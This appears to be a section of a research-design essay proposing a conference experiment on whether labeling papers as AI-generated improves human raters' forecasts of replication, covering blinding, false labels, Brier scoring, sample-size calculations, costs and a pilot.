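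This sample represents AI research that human authors thought worth submitting. To include fully automated research, the organizers would need the developers of such systems to hand over every paper a system finished, including the bad ones.

### Assigning the raters

About 1,100 raters could judge ten papers each. For each rater, a computer would randomly pick five papers to show without source labels, and she would judge those five first. If labeled and unlabeled papers alternated, she would soon notice the missing labels and start guessing the sources.

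The judgment conference avoided this problem by assigning each reviewer to one system. But as Boudreau points out, differences between the reviewers then get mixed up with the difference between the systems. If every rater uses both systems, a strict rater lowers both averages, so the study can compare the level of the forecasts as well as their order. The labels always come in the second half, however, when raters may be tired or more practiced. Another 100 raters could judge ten papers without any labels, to show how much forecasts change between the halves anyway.

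A conference can manage an experiment of this size. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment at ICML 2026 in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*. It compared two policies on whether reviewers may use language models. They found 8,387 reviewers willing to work under either policy, randomly assigned 1,920 of them to one policy or the other, and got 940 papers with at least one review from each group. They caution that the reviewers who qualified were not typical of all reviewers, so a study of labels should record who declines to take part.

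The test should also ask raters about their attitudes to AI before they start. In *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), 254 people read a very short story with a human label, an AI label or no author line. The labels had no reliable effect on average, but people who viewed AI more favorably were more willing to recommend the stories labeled as AI-written. A label that raises some raters' forecasts and lowers others' could have no average effect and still change which papers get high forecasts.

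### What raters write down

Each rater gives the paper a score from 1 to 10, as reviewers usually do, and then estimates the probability of a few specific events. For example, a new team testing the method on new data within a year might find a statistically significant improvement in the direction the paper claims, or a ten-hour search might find an error that undercuts a main claim. Raters could also forecast citations, but these shouldn't decide the result because the people citing the paper will probably know its source.

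The organizers can pay raters according to their Brier scores, which gives them a reason to be honest. A rater who believes a paper has a 70% chance of replicating gets the best expected score by reporting 0.7. If she exaggerates to 0.9, her expected score worsens from 0.21 to 0.25.

After a rater submits her forecasts for an unlabeled paper, she estimates the probability that an AI did the research. The form should not mention this question in advance, because a rater who expects it will look for clues as she reads.

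### When blinding fails

Blinding reviewers to an author's identity often fails. In the trial reported in *The effects of blinding on the quality of peer review* (McNutt, Evans and colleagues, 1990), an assistant removed the names from 127 medical manuscripts, and blinding succeeded for 73% of the reviewers. According to Boudreau, the assistant retyped title pages and covered identifying details with opaque tape, but left in the authors' citations of their own work. In the *BMJ* experiment, 26% of the blinded reviewers correctly named the authors.

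AI authorship may be easier to hide. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 recent studies of whether people can recognize AI-generated content. People did clearly better than chance in only 2 of the 24 results on text. In a study of full-length manuscripts, 20 experienced surgeons were right 54% of the time.

Telling raters that some papers may be AI-generated may help them see through the blinding. In another study in that review, with only 21 participants, people talked with a partner by text. Those who knew in advance that the partner might be a chatbot identified it correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who didn't know. The reviewers in the trial of *The AI Scientist-v2* also knew that some papers might be AI-generated and could opt out, which is the decent way to run such a study.

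A real difference between the panels is harder to detect when some blind raters know a paper's source. If 27% of them know it and rate as labeled raters would, a true difference of 0.10 between the two panels' correlations shrinks to about 0.073. The number of papers required is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so the study would need nearly twice as many.

Dropping the blind raters who correctly guess the source could bias the result, because they probably differ from the other raters in other ways. In the *BMJ* experiment, hiding the names roughly halved the odds that a reviewer would recommend rejection. Excluding the reviewers who had identified the authors lowered the odds to about 0.3 times those of reviewers who saw the names. The larger effect may be the true effect of blinding, or it may arise because reviewers who recognize a research team know the subject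 better and are harder to please.

A rater may also guess that a paper came from AI because she thinks it is bad. The main analysis should therefore keep every rater in her assigned group and use the guesses only to estimate how well the blinding worked.

### Adding a false label

In the study so far, every label is true, so only AI papers have an AI label. If the label lowers forecasts for those papers, raters may be reacting to the word "AI" or to faults they found because the label made them look for faults. False labels can help separate these two explanations.

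Suppose the AI label lowers forecasts for AI papers by 0.15 on average. The organizers also show some raters human papers falsely labeled as AI work, and the false label lowers those forecasts by 0.10. Raters seem to deduct about 0.10 for the label alone, and the other 0.05 probably reflects something they noticed in the AI papers. This assumes that raters react equally strongly to the label in both cases, which may be wrong if they find the label easier to believe when a paper reads like AI writing.

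The false labels show where the deduction comes from, but it takes the replications to show whether it was right.

The ethical problem is that the organizers would be telling raters something untrue about a real person's work. Earlier experiments mostly avoided this. Huber and colleagues named only one of their paper's two real authors, so they withheld information but stated nothing false. Leysen and colleagues put false statements on real submissions, but only AI reviewers read them, and the team did not name the papers or publish the altered versions.

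False labels would be easier to defend if they couldn't affect anyone's career. Boudreau describes an experiment by Nakamura and colleagues in which reviewers judged 1,200 old NIH applications with no funding at stake. The conference could likewise not use any of the study's ratings in its decisions. It should also ask the authors' permission and tell raters afterwards which labels were false.

Raters should be told beforehand that a few labels will be wrong. This warning would undermine the experiment if false labels were common. If half the papers come from AI and a third of all labels are wrong, a paper labeled as AI work has a 67% chance of being AI work, and a paper labeled as human work has a 33% chance. A sensible rater would then react only a third as strongly to the labels as she would if they were reliable.

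But this part of the study needs very few false labels. If individual forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.2, about 150 ratings of human papers falsely labeled as AI are enough to detect a difference of 0.05 between how raters react to the AI label on human papers and on AI papers. Only about 5% of the AI labels would then be wrong, so raters would have little reason to ignore them. The organizers would also have to edit the papers carefully so that nothing in them contradicts the labels, since a few papers in Leysen and colleagues' study mentioned AI use elsewhere and the reviewers noticed.

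Another extra group, which would involve no deception, could be blind raters who check every paper against a list of common faults in AI research, such as copied methods or leaked test data. If their forecasts were as good as the labeled raters', a conference could use the list instead of the label.

### Comparing the forecasts

The organizers should publish the analysis plan before the ratings begin and name one main test in it. With several outcomes and two groups of papers, some comparison will probably favor each side by chance. A plan can also turn out to be impractical. *Blinded versus Unblinded Review* had a plan, but its supplement, *Single- vs. double-blind review*, lists eight departures from it, including giving up on collecting citation counts for about 1,100 authors.

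The main test here could be whether blind and labeled forecasts have different correlations with replication among the AI papers. Both panels judge the same papers, so if a batch of papers happens to be hard to forecast, both correlations tend to fall together. The test has to allow for this. It uses the *Fisher transformation*, which rescales a correlation *r* so that its random error is about the same size whatever its true value:

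*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*))

Write *a* and *b* for the two panels' correlations with the outcome and *s* for their correlation with each other. The correlation between the errors in the two *z* values is then about

*c* = [*s*(1 − *a*² − *b*²) − ½*ab*(1 − *a*² − *b*² − *s*²)] / [(1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)]

and the difference between the *z* values has a standard error of √(2(1 − *c*)/(*N* − 3)), where *N* is the number of papers.

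These formulas assume that each paper's ratings are independent of the others', but each person rates ten papers. The analyst should therefore also recompute the result many times, randomly resampling both papers and raters each time.

The analyst can subtract the labeled panel's Brier score from the blind panel's on each paper and average the differences. She should do this with the original forecasts and again after correcting each panel's forecasts for its average error, estimating the correction on half of the papers and testing it on the other half. If the labeled panel's advantage disappears after the correction, anyone with good records of past outcomes could get the same benefit from blind forecasts.

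Testing whether blind and labeled ratings predict better together than alone requires panels of equal size. With six raters of each kind, a mixed panel of three blind and three labeled raters can be compared with six raters of one kind. The gain from mixing is likely to be small. Suppose that three-person panels of either kind correlate at 0.25 with replication, that blind and labeled panels correlate at 0.40 with each other, and that individual raters agree about as well as those at the judgment conference. The mixed panel would then correlate at 0.30 with replication, compared with about 0.285 for six raters of one kind.

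The analyst should report all of this for the AI papers alone and again for the AI and human papers together, because marking down every AI paper by the same amount can change the ranking only in the combined sample.

### How many papers the study needs

By convention, researchers plan for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The formulas above then give

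papers needed = 3 + 15.7 × (1 − *c*) / (*z*₁ − *z*₂)²

Suppose the labeled forecasts correlate with replication at 0.30, the blind forecasts correlate with it at 0.20, and the two sets correlate with each other at 0.50. Then *c* is 0.477 and the *z* values are 0.310 and 0.203, so the study needs about 720 papers. If the two panels rated different papers, each panel would need about 1,380 papers.

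Smaller differences are much more expensive. Telling 0.25 from 0.20 takes about 2,900 papers.

Adding raters is often cheaper than adding papers, because averaging over more people reduces the noise that hides the difference. The panels at the judgment conference had at least three reviewers each and correlated with each other at 0.54, which implies a correlation of about 0.28 between two individual reviewers. The table uses this figure to show how panel size changes the first example. The last column assumes each replication costs $2,700, which is what Si and colleagues paid someone to carry out one idea.

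| Raters per panel | Labeled correlation | Blind correlation | Papers needed | Total ratings | Cost of replications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 2,130 | 4,260 | $5.8 million |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 720 | 4,320 | $1.9 million |
| 6 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 380 | 4,560 | $1.0 million |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 250 | 5,000 | $0.7 million |

The total number of ratings hardly changes, but the number of papers to replicate falls by almost 90%. Going from six to ten raters per paper reduces that number by less than going from three to six, and a study of only 250 papers would reveal little about particular AI systems or topics. Six raters per paper is therefore a reasonable compromise.

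Teams will not finish every replication they start. The SCORE teams completed 164 of 198, or 83%. At that rate, the organizers need to start with about 460 AI papers to end up with 380. The extra papers make up for the lost precision but not for the bias that arises if difficult papers drop out more often, so the teams should work hardest to finish those.

With 380 papers, the Brier comparison can detect quite large errors in the average level of ratings. If blind raters overrate AI papers by 0.14 on average and the label exactly corrects this, the comparison has about an 80% chance of detecting the error.

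The study would need more papers if its replications often missed real effects. According to *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioral sciences*, the median SCORE replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. With three raters per panel, the study would need about 1,200 papers instead of 720 if every replication had only an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and half the claims were true.

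### The cost, and a cheaper pilot

At $2,700 each, 920 replications cost about $2.5 million. If raters receive $100 per paper, the main study's 11,040 ratings and the 1,000 from raters who see no labels add another $1.2 million. The true cost could be much higher, because Si and colleagues' projects were small and their $2,700 figure leaves out computing.

Research that needs new human participants would also take longer. SCORE began in 2019, according to The New York Times, and the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) announced the project's main results that April.

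A pilot could use work that software can check. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) had AI agents reanalyze ten published papers to see whether their conclusions survived other defensible choices of method. The ten assessments cost $553, with a median of $56 per paper and 3.2 hours of agent time. The approach only works for papers with available data and usable code or documentation, and a conclusion that depends on one choice of method isn't necessarily wrong. The agents can also make mistakes. The organizers should remove the AI-use section before an agent sees a paper, since AI reviewers react to it, and avoid using the same model that wrote the paper.

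A pilot with 120 papers and three raters per panel would cost $72,000 for the ratings and about $7,000 for the reanalyses. It could reliably detect only a very large difference, such as the one between correlations of 0.44 and 0.20. But it would show whether the blinding works, how much raters disagree and what share of papers fail, which the organizers need to know before they spend millions.

Researchers can cheaply test the wording of the label on AI reviewers. Leysen and colleagues' 23,652 AI reviews cost about $1,380, or 5.8 cents each. AI reviewers can't replace human raters, but testing on them might show that two labels intended to mean the same thing get very different reactions.

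### Rating blind first and learning the source later

After finishing all ten papers, each rater can learn the sources of the five she judged without labels and revise her forecasts for them. She must not learn the sources earlier, because knowing how many of the first five came from AI would affect her later forecasts.

The revised forecasts test a compromise that a conference could adopt, in which it records each rater's forecast before and after the rater learns the source. The conference would then have an impartial first judgment as well as one that uses the information in the source. The difference between the two would also show how much each rater deducts for AI work. A rater who learns that an AI ran the experiments could go back to the code before revising.

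A revised forecast is likely to stay close to the original, however, because people don't like to abandon a number they have just written down. If the two forecasts have a correlation of 0.90 with each other, about 150 papers are enough to distinguish a correlation with outcomes of 0.30 from one of 0.20, but raters who barely change their forecasts are unlikely to produce a difference that large. Distinguishing 0.25 from 0.20 would take about 600 papers. Raters also learn the source too late for it to guide their first reading, so those who don't reread the paper lose one of the label's main advantages. Researchers can measure this loss by comparing the revised forecasts with those of raters who saw the label from the start.

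### What each result would justify

If the panels appear to perform equally well, how much that result shows depends on how precisely the study measured the difference. With 380 AI papers and six raters per panel, the 95% interval for the difference between the correlations would be about ±0.08. Narrowing it to ±0.05 would take about 980 papers.

| Result | What it would justify | What it would not justify |
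|---|---|---|
| Blind forecasts are better among AI papers | Hiding the source from raters while still requiring authors to disclose it | Hiding the source from readers or from people who check the code |
| Labeled forecasts are better among AI papers | Showing raters the source, with the same details as in the study | Taking a fixed amount off every AI paper, or using a vaguer label |
| Labeled forecasts are better only when AI and human papers are combined | Correcting forecasts for AI papers as a group, and measuring the correction again as AI systems change | Claiming that labels help raters pick out the best AI papers |
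| No difference, with a narrow interval | Choosing a policy for its fairness or cost | Assuming that the label makes no difference to individual authors |
| No difference, with a wide interval | Running a larger study | Claiming that either policy is as accurate as the other |
| Blind forecasts are better for replication, labeled ones for citations | Hiding the source when the aim is to find sound work | Declaring an overall winner, or treating the citation result as proof that labels reveal quality |
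| Forecasts revised after learning the source beat both | Collecting a blind forecast first, then revealing the source and asking for a second | Skipping the blind forecast to save time |
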